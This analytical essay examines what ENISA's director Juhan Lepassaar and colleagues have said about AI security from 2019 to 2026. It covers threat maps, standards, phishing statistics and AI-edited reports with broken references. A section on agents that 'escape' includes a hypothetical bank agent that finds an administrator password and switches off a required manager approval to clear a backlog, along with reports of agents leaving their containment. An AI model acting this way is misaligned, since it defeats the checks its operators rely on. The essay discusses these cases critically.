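# What ENISA's leadership has said about AI security under Juhan Lepassaar

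## Who speaks for ENISA, and with what authority

The European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA) is the EU's expert body on the security of networks, software and data. It was founded in 2004 as the European Network and Information Security Agency and is based in Athens. Juhan Lepassaar, an Estonian official, has been its Executive Director since October 2019. When he arrived, the agency's head still mentioned artificial intelligence mostly in lists of coming technologies. By July 2026, the agency had devoted a whole paper to cybersecurity in "the frontier AI era" (ENISA, 2026). Frontier models are the most capable AI models of their time. Lepassaar and his senior colleagues have talked about AI in press releases, forewords, interviews and hearings. How much authority their statements carry depends on what the agency is allowed to do and who can dismiss its Executive Director.

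### What ENISA can and cannot do

ENISA works under the 2019 Cybersecurity Act, the EU law that made the agency permanent. In *ENISA* (2025), the think tank Interface lists the Act's eight fields of work. The agency advises on EU law and helps member states apply it. It trains national teams, organises exercises, and supports governments when an incident crosses borders. It also drafts certification schemes, which set the security requirements a product must meet to earn a certificate. The remaining fields are threat analysis, public awareness, research advice and cooperation with countries outside the EU. Later laws have added heavier duties, including a European database of software vulnerabilities and the Cybersecurity Reserve, a pool of private security firms on call for serious incidents.

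Nothing in that list gives ENISA power over a company that builds AI models. Under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI systems, the Commission's AI Office supervises the makers of general-purpose models, and national authorities handle most of the remaining enforcement. ENISA has a permanent seat on the Act's Advisory Forum. The forum's members give opinions when the Commission or the AI Board, where the member states are represented, asks for them, according to the European Commission's *AI Advisory Forum* page. The seat is recent, since the Commission appointed the forum on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026).

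ENISA's Advisory Group, a panel of experts whose opinions do not bind the agency, noted the same limit. *On the role of ENISA in cybersecurity for AI* (Beltrán Pardo, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) lists many things the agency should do about AI, from a practical guide on securing AI systems to a process for reporting flaws in them. It adds that much of this would need the collaboration of the AI Office, which has the legal competence. So if Lepassaar warns that a model is dangerous, nobody is obliged to act, but his warning can still influence the people who have the power to do so.

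ENISA's budget also limits what it can do. Udo Helmbrecht, Lepassaar's predecessor, told the Agence Europe reporter Sophie Petitjean, in *EU must address cybersecurity responsibility, sais Udo Helmbrecht*, that the agency had about 83 people in mid-2019 and should have 126 by 2020. Six years later, Interface concluded that ENISA still needed more staff than its budget would pay for, and said the EU should either fund the agency's mandate or reduce it.

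### From Helmbrecht to Lepassaar

The Commission proposes candidates for Executive Director, and the Management Board chooses one. The Commission and every member state have votes on the board, and the winner needs the support of two-thirds of the member states. Before taking office, the chosen candidate must appear before the European Parliament's industry committee and answer its questions.

According to Eurosmart, the trade association of the digital security industry, the 2019 contest should have ended in March, but the Commission had trouble with the shortlist and the national agencies were sensitive about the choice. Three candidates remained by July: Lepassaar and two national officials, one Belgian and one German. The board chose Lepassaar that month. Helmbrecht, who had held the post since 2009, attended his last board meeting on 15 October (ENISA, 2019), and Lepassaar began a five-year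 term the next day.

Eurosmart remarked on how different Helmbrecht and Lepassaar were. Helmbrecht had run Germany's Federal Office for Information Security for six years before he came to ENISA, while Lepassaar had spent his career coordinating policy. His *Curriculum Vitae*, which ENISA published, lists him as Estonia's director for EU affairs and adviser to the prime minister from 2008 to 2013, and from 2014 as head of cabinet to Andrus Ansip, the Commission vice-president for the digital single market. According to ENISA's *The Executive Director*, he led the preparation and negotiation of the Cybersecurity Act in that last job. He had just helped write the founding rules of the agency he went to Athens to run, so it is not surprising that he tends to talk about cybersecurity as a matter of getting governments to carry out laws they have already agreed.

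In a December 2018 speech, *Cybersecurity best practices*, Helmbrecht (2018), who led ENISA before Lepassaar, listed AI with robotics, quantum computing and blockchain as "disruptive technologies" that were starting to affect daily life. He said Europe should enjoy their benefits in a secure environment and that traditional approaches to security would have to adapt, but he made no point specific to AI. When Petitjean asked him the following summer what was still missing in Europe, he did not mention AI and instead said that sellers of computer devices should be liable for their security, as carmakers are for their cars.

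His staff had got further. Steve Purser, then head of core operations, spoke at a June 2019 conference on AI and crisis management, where ENISA was showing OpenCSAM, a tool that helps analysts report on the state of a cyber crisis. ENISA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) quotes him praising AI's potential and then asking that "we secure the technologies themselves before we use AI to secure other things". An earlier ENISA report on research priorities had gone further still. According to Digital Watch's *ENISA defines AI number one concern for European cybersecurity*, it raised concerns including manipulated video, the military and civilian "dual use" of AI, and AI development without supervision. Lepassaar therefore inherited an agency whose specialists were already thinking about AI, while its director was still mentioning it only as one item in a list.

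### What Lepassaar told Parliament in 2019

Lepassaar met the industry committee on 3 September 2019. Petitjean reports in *Candidate for position of Executive Director of ENISA, Juhan Lepassaar* that Mikuláš Peksa, a Czech Green MEP, questioned his skills because his CV showed training in interior design and political science. Lepassaar pointed to his record in Ansip's cabinet and the Estonian government. His priorities were the directive on network and information security (NIS, the EU's first general cybersecurity law), the pooling of expertise, and lessons from past incidents. He promised an ENISA opinion on 5G mobile networks within the month.

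According to Eurosmart's *Exchange of view with the Executive director candidate of ENISA*, Lepassaar also said at the session that the agency "cannot be a lap dog of a particular member state" and that certification should stay voluntary. CENTR's *EU Policy Update* (2019), the newsletter of an association of national internet domain registries, reports that he called for a "global standard for trust" under European leadership and for independence from the Commission.

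AI does not appear in any of the three accounts of his remarks. Summaries leave things out, but CENTR covered the incoming commissioners' AI plans in the same issue, and Eurosmart had named AI in July as one of the challenges awaiting the new Parliament. If he had said anything substantial about AI, at least one of them would probably have reported it.

Lepassaar's first statement as director did not mention AI either. In ENISA's *The EU Agency for Cybersecurity welcomes its new Executive Director*, he said, "My vision for the Agency builds on two pillars", which were the NIS Directive and the Cybersecurity Act. About a week later, ENISA and Europol, the EU's police agency, held a conference on the security of connected devices. ENISA's *Trustworthy AI requires solid Cybersecurity*, a write-up of the conference, describes AI as "the newcomer on the scene".

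### "Yes boss"

Lepassaar's first term ended in October 2024. He has stayed in office, which requires an extension by the board, and a second five-year term would end in October 2029. *Chapter V*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's edition of the relevant articles, sets out the conditions. The board must tell Parliament that it intends to extend a term, and a committee may then question the director. A director whose term has been extended cannot compete for the post again. Only the board can remove the director, and only if the Commission proposes it.

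Lepassaar cannot be reappointed, but he still answers to a board on which every member state sits. In March 2026 he was a guest on Eastern Frontline's *Europe Under Cyber Attack*, a podcast by a group of MEPs who focus mostly on Russia. When one of the hosts asked which countries were doing best at cybersecurity, he joked that the member states on his board were surely listening and that he did not want to get sacked. He gave only the score for the EU as a whole, 62.65 out of 100. ENISA measures national scores but does not publish them.

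Later the Latvian MEP Reinis Pozņaks asked whether the EU should treat Chinese technology in the energy sector as it had treated Chinese equipment in 5G networks. Lepassaar replied that the agency is an "implementer". Politicians tell it what to do, he said, "and then we say yes boss, we do it". Asked about counterattacks, he said that ENISA is a civilian agency that protects the internal market, and that offensive capabilities are for sovereign member states to decide on.

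This describes his legal powers accurately but understates his influence. ENISA's tasks include advising on new EU law, and Interface lists the agency's growing part in policy-making among the things that now draw it into politics. About a minute after his "yes boss" remark, Lepassaar said that every critical sector ought to make its own risk assessment and identify what it must protect. He takes roughly the same approach to AI, disclaiming any power to decide and then saying what he thinks somebody should do.

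### The other voices, and how to read them

Two other officials often speak on AI. Hans de Vries joined in April 2024 as Chief Cybersecurity and Operations Officer, after leading the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre for almost a decade and serving on ENISA's board. Florian Pennings, his associate since September 2024, was previously Microsoft's director for EU cybersecurity policy. Pennings also hosts a podcast with ENISA's spokesperson, Laura Heuvinck, which the agency launched this year with an episode on frontier AI (ENISA, 2026).

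According to his official biography, Pennings also coordinates the agency's work on "the new mandate". In January 2026 the Commission proposed a revision of the Cybersecurity Act that would change ENISA's tasks. The revision can take effect only once Parliament and the Council, where the member-state governments sit, have both adopted it, so the 2019 Act still applied when Lepassaar called himself an implementer two months later. Enforcement of the AI Act rests on a separate law in any case. The revision matters more for interpreting ENISA's warnings, because an agency that is short of staff and whose mandate is under negotiation has a reason to stress that threats are growing. The warnings may still be true, but readers have good reason to ask for the evidence behind them.

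A quotation in a press release is weak evidence of what the speaker thinks, because staff usually draft it and colleagues clear it. Lepassaar's first-day vision, for example, follows its two pillars with a sentence of about sixty words that begins "Developing further synergies", has no main verb and reads like written text rather than speech. Press release quotations, forewords and prepared speeches are good evidence of the official line and of when it changed. An edited question-and-answer piece reveals a little more of the person. A live interview or an answer to a committee, such as the hearing on AI in May 2026, reveals the most, because the speaker has to choose the words and order the argument on the spot. On the March podcast, Lepassaar called the software in Europe's products "pretty crappy", a phrase a press office would have removed.

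For facts and figures, though, live answers are the least reliable source. On the same podcast, Lepassaar said the EU's 5G risk assessment and toolbox had been in place for eight years. That cannot be right, because at his hearing in September 2019, six and a half years before the podcast, he told MEPs that the European risk assessment was still to come. The slip is harmless, but he quotes AI statistics in the same offhand way, and those need checking against whatever report they came from.

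### Three senses of AI security

ENISA's people use "AI security" to mean three different things. Suppose a bank trains a model on past card payments to score how closely each new payment resembles fraud, and blocks payments that score too high.

A thief might attack the model by slipping false records into its training data, so that one kind of fraud comes to look normal, or by sending small test payments until he learns what gets through. Securing AI means protecting the system itself from attacks like these.

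A different thief uses AI as his tool and never touches the bank's model. He trains an imitation of it on stolen payment records and rehearses his fraud on the copy until it raises no alarm. Or he has a language model write to the bank's customers in the bank's name. Even perfect protection of the bank's own model wouldn't stop those letters.

The bank uses its model to catch thieves, which is an example of AI as a defender's tool. The first thief was trying to corrupt that same model, which is why Purser wanted the technology secured before anyone relied on it.

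Beltrán Pardo and colleagues trace the three-way division to an ENISA report of December 2020, so it predates the chatbots. Pennings drew the same division in February 2026, when the European Science-Media Hub asked him in *Cybersecurity threats*, an interview for the European Parliament's science and technology panel, whether AI was more of an opportunity or a threat. He said that attackers use it as an "optimisation tool", that it is "a new point of exposure", and that it can strengthen security operations. He did not say which of these matters most.

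## AI as a system to be secured and controlled

By 2020 Lepassaar was treating AI as a subject of its own, starting with the security of AI systems themselves. That year ENISA set up an expert group on the subject, with 15 members and seven observers, including the Commission and Europol, according to Digital Watch's *ENISA launches working group on AI cybersecurity*. The members came from companies such as Airbus and Mastercard, from universities, and from national bodies such as Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. Their job was to advise the agency and help it map the threats to AI and write guidelines proportionate to the risks.

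### Mapping what needs protection

ENISA published the map in December 2020 as *AI Cybersecurity Challenges*. Its editors, Apostolos Malatras and Georgia Dede, held that one must know what an AI system consists of before one can secure it. They divided the system's life into twelve stages, from defining a business goal to checking whether the finished model has benefited the business. They then listed the assets worth protecting at each stage, sorted them into six classes (data, models, people, processes, tools and artefacts), and matched threats to them.

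The bank with the fraud-scoring model has to guard not only the trained model but also the work of collecting and cleaning payment records, having staff mark some of them as fraud, training the model, putting it into service and retraining it as customers' habits change. A thief who cannot get at the model might bribe someone who marks the records. If the bank starts from a model that another company trained, it inherits that company's mistakes, which is why ENISA singled out the supply chain as an area of particular concern.

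Some of the threats ENISA mapped need no attacker. They include accidental damage and a model's "lack of robustness", for instance when incoming data drift away from its training data. ENISA's idea of securing AI therefore covered faulty behaviour from the beginning.

ENISA went further in a discussion of data protection law, writing that humans "will never be able to predict", at the design stage, everything that might impair an AI system. It argued that AI systems are "logic systems" and so may be inconsistent or incomplete. That reasoning seems borrowed from mathematical logic and hardly describes a neural network trained on examples. But the conclusion holds, because no designer can list every situation a system will meet. This is a problem for Lepassaar's argument about AI agents in 2026.

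The report had less to offer on how to protect all these things. According to Digital Watch's *ENISA publishes report on AI cybersecurity challenges*, it recommended a toolbox of concrete countermeasures, more research, and cooperation across borders and industries. ENISA promised in its press release to work out the countermeasures and publish guidelines later.

In a brief statement at the launch, Lepassaar called cybersecurity "one of the bases of trustworthy solutions for Artificial Intelligence" and said a common understanding of the threats would be key to Europe's "widespread deployment and acceptance" of AI. ENISA quotes him making a stronger claim ten weeks earlier, at a workshop it hosted with the Greek MEP Eva Kaili, where he called cybersecurity "the foundation" of trustworthy AI and a "springboard" for its secure deployment. The report contains nearly the same two sentences, but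 with "can be one of the foundations" in place of "is the foundation". Most likely, staff wrote all three versions and somebody toned the claim down. The weaker wording is right, since a perfectly secure system can still be biased or useless.

ENISA's official position in 2020 was that Europeans would accept AI if it was secure. Lepassaar presented security as a way to get the technology into use.

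A year later ENISA published *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms*, which supplied some of the missing countermeasures. It covers the vulnerabilities of 40 commonly used algorithms, according to the trade news service Knowledgespeak, and lists security controls for them. It also raises a problem missing from the 2020 slogans, which is how to choose controls without harming the system's performance. For example, the bank could train its model to ignore small oddities in the payment records. That would make it harder for a thief to corrupt the model with a few false entries, but the model would also miss some small frauds.

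### After the chatbots

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. In April 2023 ENISA published a study of standards for AI security, and Lepassaar began his statement by mentioning the "advanced chatbot platforms" that consumers and businesses were already using. He said in ENISA's *Mind the Gap in Standardisation of Cybersecurity for Artificial Intelligence* that the questions raised by AI "come down to our capacity to assess its impact" and to "monitor and control it".

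This was a change of message. In 2020, widespread deployment lay in the future and security was going to make it possible. By 2023, the public had started using AI without waiting for it to be secured, and the open question was whether anybody could keep up with what people were using. The word "control" was new in his statements on AI, and he used it in the sense of an inspector controlling a product. He wanted to make AI "cyber secure and robust for its full potential to unfold", and he proposed doing so through "adequate standards". Nothing in the statement suggests a system that might get away from its operators.

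ENISA found in the study that, because AI systems are software, general standards for information security and quality management already cover much of AI security, provided that somebody writes guidance on how to apply them. The gaps were specific to machine learning, where standards were still needed for tracing where data came from and for testing systems that learn. The people who would check products against the security requirements of the draft AI Act might also need better tools and skills. ENISA recommended a common terminology, reliable metrics and closer cooperation between the committees that write standards.

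That work is useful, but it falls short of what Lepassaar called for. A standard can require a company to test its chatbot in a certain way, but it doesn't give anyone the capacity to control the chatbot unless a test exists that shows how the chatbot will behave. In 2023, testing procedures were one of the gaps.

ENISA was also looking into an EU certification scheme for AI at the time. Almost two years later, *AI and Cybersecurity* (Pascu, 2025), a set of slides by one of the agency's experts, still listed obstacles. One was systems that retrain or keep learning. A certificate covers the product that the tester examined, and a model that has since learned from new data is not exactly the same product. The other was how to handle aspects of trustworthiness that lie outside cybersecurity but may affect it.

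Lepassaar returned to the subject on 7 June 2023, when ENISA released a batch of reports on AI. "We need to scrutinise how these systems work," he said, if Europe wants both secure AI and privacy. He added that security and system performance had to be properly balanced. Mangin quotes him in *Artificial intelligence, ENISA recommends more testing and collaboration to limit cybersecurity risks*, a report for Agence Europe. According to Mangin, the agency's study of research needs called for test beds for AI security tools, standard ways to assess how well a system preserves privacy, and an observatory on AI and cyber threats. Another report, on good practice, recommended that data scientists and security specialists work together and that member states agree on an ethical framework. ComplexDiscovery's *Good Cybersecurity Practices for AI* adds that this report recommended managing risk throughout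 a system's life and covering social threats as well as technical ones.

The 2020 report had already warned about "black-box" models, whose workings nobody can readily inspect, and the 2021 report had raised concerns about performance. As in 2019, the agency's specialists were two or three years ahead of its director. The change in 2023 was that Lepassaar made these points himself. His remark about balance matters most, because he acknowledged in it that security involves trade-offs, which the springboard metaphor leaves out.

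ENISA's standing description of AI security changed less than its director's statements did. On its web page *Artificial Intelligence and Next Gen Technologies*, which postdates the AI Act, ENISA still warns that AI "could open new avenues for manipulation and attack methods". The press release for the 2020 workshop used almost the same words.

### What the Advisory Group asked for

In June 2025 ENISA's Advisory Group issued an opinion that tried to turn the general concern about AI security into a list of tasks. The opinion does not bind ENISA, and it reflects what outside experts wanted rather than what Lepassaar had agreed to do.

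The experts wanted ENISA to press for "explainability in all AI systems", meaning that people should be able to find out why a system produced a given result. Beltrán Pardo and colleagues argued that if an attacker has tampered with a system nobody can explain, the organisation that runs it may be unable to investigate what happened or repair the damage. They also asked the agency to distinguish between AI that supports a decision and AI that makes one. The bank's model makes a decision when it blocks a payment, so an attacker who corrupts it does harm at once. If the model only flagged payments for a clerk to decide on, the attacker would still have to get past the clerk.

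The group was franker about testing than the press statements had been. It wrote that AI systems "are not always complete, predictable and repeatable", so their evaluation has to continue while they are in use. It asked for minimum security standards for different kinds of system, with metrics and benchmarks to measure them by. Its model for enforcement was aviation. A European body might order changes to an AI system already in service, or keep it off the market until its maker has fixed it, much as the EU's aviation safety agency does with aircraft. For that to work, every AI system operating in the EU would need a declared "responsible" owner whom the authorities could contact.

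The group also proposed that the next Cyber Europe, ENISA's large crisis exercise, include an attacker who manipulates an AI model into making different decisions in a critical field such as energy, medicine or finance. It wanted criteria for declaring an "AI cyber emergency" and recovery procedures that include checking a retrained model for hidden backdoors.

This is much more than an understaffed agency can do, and the group seems to have known it. It ended its summary by saying that the job required a change in the whole agency and that adding a few projects to the work programme would not be enough.

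### Lepassaar on agents that "escape"

In 2025 the Advisory Group wrote that organisations were "starting to delegate" decisions to AI. By the autumn of 2026, AI agents were in the news for how they had used such powers. Daily Baltic's *EU cybersecurity chief says AI exploits freedom humans give it* (2026) mentions reports of AI systems that had apparently broken into companies without human oversight, and of a breach of Australian government databases. At the United Nations in late September, some AI researchers and executives warned that people might lose control of the technology.

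Lepassaar told the Estonian public broadcaster ERR that talk of AI agents escaping does not accurately describe how they work. Daily Baltic published an English paraphrase of his argument on 1 October, so its exact wording is not reliable, but the reasoning is clear. He described an AI agent as a program that uses a language model in repeated cycles to plan, analyse and adjust its actions until it reaches a goal. People set the goal and the limits within which the agent works. Problems arise when they give it too much freedom, fail to allow for what it can do, or make mistakes in its design. The loopholes that agents exploit are instructions that people left too flexible. He therefore concluded that agents are neither conscious nor acting independently.

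His description of the program is correct, but it leaves out who chooses the steps. A programmer writes each step of ordinary software in advance, whereas in an agent the programmer writes the loop and the language model produces the next step in each cycle. Suppose the bank tells an agent to clear a backlog of disputed payments by Friday. When the agent tries to close a case, the system refuses because a manager has to approve it. In the next cycle, the model takes the refusal into account and searches for another way. It finds an administrator's password in an old file, uses it in the following cycle to switch off the approval step, and clears the backlog by Thursday. People set the goal and required the approval, but no person chose the method the agent used.

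The manager's problem is that the bank's approval rule has stopped working, and the problem is the same whether or not the agent is conscious.

People set the goals and limits in the instructions they type, but they only partly set how a model tends to go about a task, because its makers shape that indirectly through training. EU law has changed on this point. The draft AI Act that ENISA quoted in 2023 defined AI as software that works towards "human-defined objectives". Legislators dropped that phrase and wrote "explicit or implicit objectives" in the adopted Act.

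Setting a limit on an AI agent does not ensure that the agent stays within it. Zorz (2026), in *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers*, reports that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, cited cases of agents that had escaped the environments built to contain them.

His claim that the harm comes from too much freedom or faulty design is so broad that it would fit almost any case. Whenever an agent gets out of its enclosure, somebody can afterwards call the gap it went through a design fault. If ENISA was right in 2020 that designers can never foresee everything that may go wrong, such faults are normal in AI systems, even those designed with care. The claim does fit at least one prominent case. In July 2026 news broke that OpenAI's testing had led to a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to ZN.ua's *Атака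 ШІ OpenAI на Hugging Face*, a Ukrainian news report, experts traced the incident to five main mistakes.

So the conclusion does not follow. Lepassaar has good grounds for rejecting the idea that a machine has developed a will of its own, but "escaping human control" can also mean that a system does something its operators did not want and could not prevent, which is close to what he himself describes. A lorry that rolls downhill because the driver forgot the handbrake is out of control, even though the cause is entirely human.

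His account can still be defended because it gives people specific problems to fix. A bank that learns its agent had too many permissions can remove some, keep passwords away from the agent and test the limits before relying on them, whereas a warning that AI may escape control gives the bank nothing to act on. Since 2025 the Advisory Group has wanted a responsible owner for every system. In July 2026 ENISA reported that the stakeholders it had consulted saw a need for "human-gated" AI workflows, in which a person has to approve certain steps. His account also keeps the blame on the company, which might otherwise find it convenient to say "the AI escaped" after an accident. A regulator should not accept that explanation.

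This is persuasive advice for anyone running an agent today, but it is weaker as a forecast because it depends on people still being able to find and fix the faults in time.

Another Estonian specialist had made a similar criticism a few days before Lepassaar. Dan Bogdanov, who directs the information security institute at the technology company Cybernetica, called talk of AI breaking into servers by itself a smokescreen. In ERR's *Dan Bogdanov* (2026), he argues that it obscures growing cyber and economic risks that are more down-to-earth. According to the headline, he also says such talk serves stock-market interests. Lepassaar's criticism is milder, since he corrects the description without accusing anyone of a motive.

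### The Commission's different emphasis

In her State of the Union speech on 16 September 2026, two weeks before Lepassaar's remarks, von der Leyen called for frontier AI development to slow down. Zorz reports that she named two dangers, hacking "on a level we never thought possible" and self-improving models, which can help build more capable versions of themselves. She treated the cases of agents escaping, and others in which agents had inserted malicious code, as an early sign of worse to come.

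She and Lepassaar could agree on every fact of an incident and still ask different questions about it. He would ask what the people running the agent did wrong, so his remedies apply to whoever designs or deploys an agent. She would ask what the next model will be able to do, which leads her to remedies for the few companies that train frontier models. His account is least useful on self-improvement, because when a model helps to design its successor, it is no longer a given that people set the limits, and somebody has to make sure that they do.

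Her case also has gaps. Her claim that today's escapes foreshadow worse ones is a forecast, and to support it she cited unnamed heads of AI companies, who she said had told the EU it was "time to slow down on the self-recursive models". She did not announce any rule that would make a company slow down. In Zorz's summary, her answer to the hacking threat is to work with Canada, the UK and others on evaluating models, and to invite the leading laboratories to discuss how the EU could support their own efforts.

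Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission vice-president responsible for technology and security, told Finnish television in August that the most serious security threat from AI was people losing control of it, according to Anadolu Agency's *AB, yapay zekanın insan kontrolünden çıkmasını ciddi güvenlik riski görüyor*. Lepassaar rejected that description five weeks later. He was publicly disagreeing with the body that can propose his dismissal, which makes it more likely that the view was his own.

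In October the emphasis in Brussels shifted towards companies' duties. Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reports the EU's insistence that the AI Act is strong enough, because it forces companies to assess and reduce risks or face huge fines or even bans. A week later Virkkunen said that AI companies must keep control of their systems even though fierce competition pushes them to relax their efforts, according to Cyprus News Agency's *Η ΕΕ εκφράζει ανησυχία για έναν αγώνα δρόμου στον τομέα της ΤΝ* (2026). Lepassaar could agree, since this puts the responsibility on people. But Virkkunen's point about competition adds a cause that is missing from Daily Baltic's account of his argument. Companies may give their agents too much freedom because they fear falling behind, and better instructions will not remove that fear.

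## AI as a tool for attackers

Lepassaar was warning about attackers' use of AI well before agents were in the news. Unlike an agent that exceeds its limits, which is a problem for its operator, a criminal's language model does what the criminal wants. Lepassaar's general claim is that AI makes attackers stronger, which can mean four things.

AI can help criminals carry out more phishing attacks. Someone impersonating a bank can use a language model to write to a hundred thousand customers instead of a few hundred. The messages can also be more convincing, because they no longer contain the clumsy sentences that used to give the sender away. The sender needs less skill too, and doesn't have to know the customers' language. AI may also help attackers exploit newly announced software flaws faster, leaving the bank less time to install the patch.

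Each version needs its own evidence. A count of attacks bears only on the first. Testing the second would require comparing how many customers fall for the letters with and without AI. The third depends on who the attackers are and what they could do before. The fourth is the easiest to check in principle, because it requires only the dates when the flaw became known and when somebody first used it. Lepassaar moves between the versions without saying so, and his most striking AI figure relates to a different version from the one he cited it for.

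### Elections first

When ENISA presented its Threat Landscape in October 2023, it warned that AI-enabled information manipulation could put the European elections of June 2024 at risk. This is the second version, more convincing deception, but the targets would be voters and the attacker would not be after their money.

Lepassaar said little about AI when the Associated Press interviewed him in 2024, shortly before the vote. In the interview, carried by the news platform Nordot, he said that hacktivist attacks on European infrastructure had doubled between the last quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2024. Hacktivists are politically motivated groups that mainly seek to cause disruption, and he described their campaign as part of Russia's war against Ukraine. He also said the member states' cybersecurity agencies had told him that "AI-enabled disinformation and information manipulation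 is a big threat", but he gave no figure for it. Euronews published a version of the interview under the title *Disruptive attacks double in EU in recent months, cybersecurity chief says*, which accurately reflects his emphasis.

Attackers' use of AI would have been hard to quantify. In *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025*, Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues (2025) took their cases of foreign manipulation from the EU's diplomatic service, which had selected them according to its own priorities. All were suspected Russian operations. They warned against inferring general trends from this sample.

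### "Losing this game"

For the rest of that report, Boutemeur and colleagues analysed 4,875 incidents from July 2024 to June 2025. They wrote in the summary that AI "has become a defining element of the threat landscape", but this is hard to see in their overview of the incidents, which groups them by what the attackers did and not by whether they used AI. Hacktivists caused almost 80% of the incidents, mainly by flooding websites with traffic until they stopped responding, and the effect was usually very small. Attackers who were trying to get into a system used phishing about 60% of the time and a software vulnerability 21.3% of the time. The chapter on AI is titled "Predictable use of AI", which is more restrained than the wording in the summary.

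Al Jundi's *EU consistently targeted by diverse yet convergent threat groups, ENISA warns* quotes Lepassaar's statement at the launch, which began with how "intertwined" the systems people rely on are. The report's phrase about AI spread further than his statement. The European Commission (2026) repeated the phrase almost word for word in a communication on AI and cybersecurity, and the Hungarian text held by the Council of the EU cites ENISA's report as the source.

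In January 2026 Lepassaar told Politico that Europe was losing to its attackers. ISA, a US industry group, quotes him as saying, "We are not catching up, we're losing this game, and we're losing massively." According to Florentine's *EU must totally rethink cyber defense, chief says*, he cited attacks on Poland's power grid and more than 5,000 attacks a minute on Germany's central bank. He also said that the time attackers need to exploit a software flaw had shrunk from two months to one day.

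That last remark is the fourth version of the claim, and it leaves out AI. He doesn't blame AI for the speed, or for anything else, in either account of the interview. He complained about European defences, which he thought needed "a rethink" and new infrastructure at EU level. He also called the current proposal to enlarge ENISA's staff insufficient, so he was bargaining for his agency while describing the threat. The figure of 5,000 attacks a minute is weak evidence for the threat or for the need for more staff, because an automated probe that the bank's systems block in a fraction of a second can count as an attack. Two months later, Lepassaar himself said that such numbers are so massive that they don't tell you anything.

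### Where the 80% came from

AI came up within the first minutes of a podcast Lepassaar recorded with Pozņaks and the Estonian MEP Jaak Madison, which Eastern Frontline released on 23 March 2026. Lepassaar said that criminals and states use the same language models as everybody else, and that phishing is getting more sophisticated "because 80% of phishing is AI enabled". According to Eastern Frontline's transcript, he immediately went on to describe a neighbour or daughter who calls for help and asks for your PIN codes. A listener would conclude that four out of five such calls involve AI, presumably to imitate a voice.

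ENISA's 2025 report contains a similar figure, but it is about something else. In the summary, Boutemeur and colleagues wrote that by early 2025 AI-supported phishing "reportedly" made up "more than 80 percent of observed social engineering activity worldwide". The word "reportedly" indicates that the figure came from another source. Social engineering means tricking people instead of breaking into machines, and it includes phone calls and text messages. *Reading the ENISA Threat Landscape 2025 report* (Paganini, 2025) reproduces a narrower claim from the body of the report, that over 80% of phishing emails identified between September 2024 and February 2025 used AI "to some extent".

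Those dates and that number almost certainly come from KnowBe4's *Phishing Threat Trends Report* (2025), which closely matches both. KnowBe4, which sells email security, reported that 82.6% of phishing emails "utilized AI" between 15 September 2024 and 14 February 2025. Its data came from its own product, KnowBe4 Defend, which looks for malicious messages in customers' email. The sample therefore includes only phishing emails that Defend detected, and no phone calls.

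KnowBe4 printed the 82.6% on a page of headline numbers without explaining how it decided that an email had used AI. For 2024 as a whole it gave 73.8%, this time for emails that "exhibited some use of AI", again without describing a test. The average phishing email in the sample was about 188 words long, and it is difficult to tell whether a person or a model wrote so short a text.

The examples in the report suggest a broad notion of AI use. Much of the report concerns "polymorphic" campaigns, in which criminals send many nearly identical emails and change a small detail in each, such as a string of random characters at the end of the subject line. A filter that has learned to block one of them may then let the next one through. AI can help with this, but any programmer could write a short script that adds random characters. In another example, the attackers padded a malicious file with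 AI-generated text, which the victim never sees, so that security scanners would take longer to read it. If emails like these are part of the 82.6%, the figure is better evidence that AI helps get large numbers of messages past filters than that it helps deceive people, so it supports the first version of the claim better than the second.

The meaning widened at each step. KnowBe4's figure was a share of the phishing emails that its own product detected. In the body of ENISA's report it became a share of phishing emails in general, and in the summary a share of all social engineering worldwide. Lepassaar dropped "reportedly", used the present tense for a figure from the winter of 2024–25 and illustrated it with phone calls. ENISA had also repeated the summary's sentence in its October 2025 public awareness campaign. That month, KnowBe4's blog post *Phishing Remains the Top Initial Access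 Vector in Cyberattacks Across Europe* quoted the sentence and attributed it to ENISA's researchers, although the number was very probably KnowBe4's own.

Lepassaar's statement may still be true. Criminals can use chatbots as easily as anyone, so the true share may well have been above 80% by March 2026. But if most office workers also draft their emails with AI, a high share among criminals shows only that they use it as other people do. To show that AI makes phishing more dangerous, ENISA would have to compare how often phishing succeeds with and without it. Its 2025 data don't allow that comparison, because about 27% of the phishing cases led to an intrusion and the outcome of the other 73% is unclear.

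Individual cases provide better evidence of convincing deception. KnowBe4 recounts how the engineering firm Arup lost about £20 million in 2024 after criminals used fake video of senior finance officials in an online meeting. KnowBe4 itself hired a man called "Kyle", who had applied with an AI-altered photograph and a stolen social security number and who tried to install malware as soon as he switched on his new laptop. He was part of a North Korean scheme to place insiders in companies. CERT-EU, which handles cyber incidents for the EU's own institutions, found that voice phishing and AI-generated fakes became more common in 2025. Lepassaar's example of the daughter on the telephone is realistic, but he had no figure for how common such calls are.

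### The faulty references

Researchers at the Westfälische Hochschule, a German university of applied sciences, found that many references in two ENISA reports from autumn 2025 did not work. In one report, 26 of the 492 footnotes were wrong, according to heise online's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*, which draws on the magazine Der Spiegel. That report appears to be the 2025 Threat Landscape, since a reporter on the story who posts as hatr said about 5% of its links were dead.

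The researchers suspected that a language model had invented the addresses. One link, supposedly to a Microsoft page about a Russian hacker group, contained the name APT29, although Microsoft calls that group Midnight Blizzard. Christian Dietrich, one of the researchers, said that a single click would have revealed the error.

ENISA admitted "deficiencies" and took responsibility for them. heise online reports that the agency cited human error and said it had used AI for "minor editorial revisions". According to osna.fm's *EU Cybersecurity Agency's AI Tools Introduce Errors into Reports*, ENISA also said that the links had changed by accident during this editing and that the core content was still valid. This may have happened, since a model asked to tidy up a text can alter a real web address as easily as it can invent one, and both lead to the same error page. But a reader with a dead link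 cannot check whether the content is valid. The likely source of the 80% figure does exist, but it is narrower than ENISA's summary of it.

The agency reissued the Threat Landscape as version 1.2 in January 2026. These errors were probably the reason, since *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*, from the Stanford research centre CISAC, says that ENISA later published a revised version with some of the links corrected. In June, ENISA (2026) published a policy on its own use of AI. It released the next Threat Landscape in September (ENISA, 2026). According to a disclaimer near the front of that report, AI helped collect and process data, experts checked the results, the report contains no AI-generated content, and every reference worked on the day of publication.

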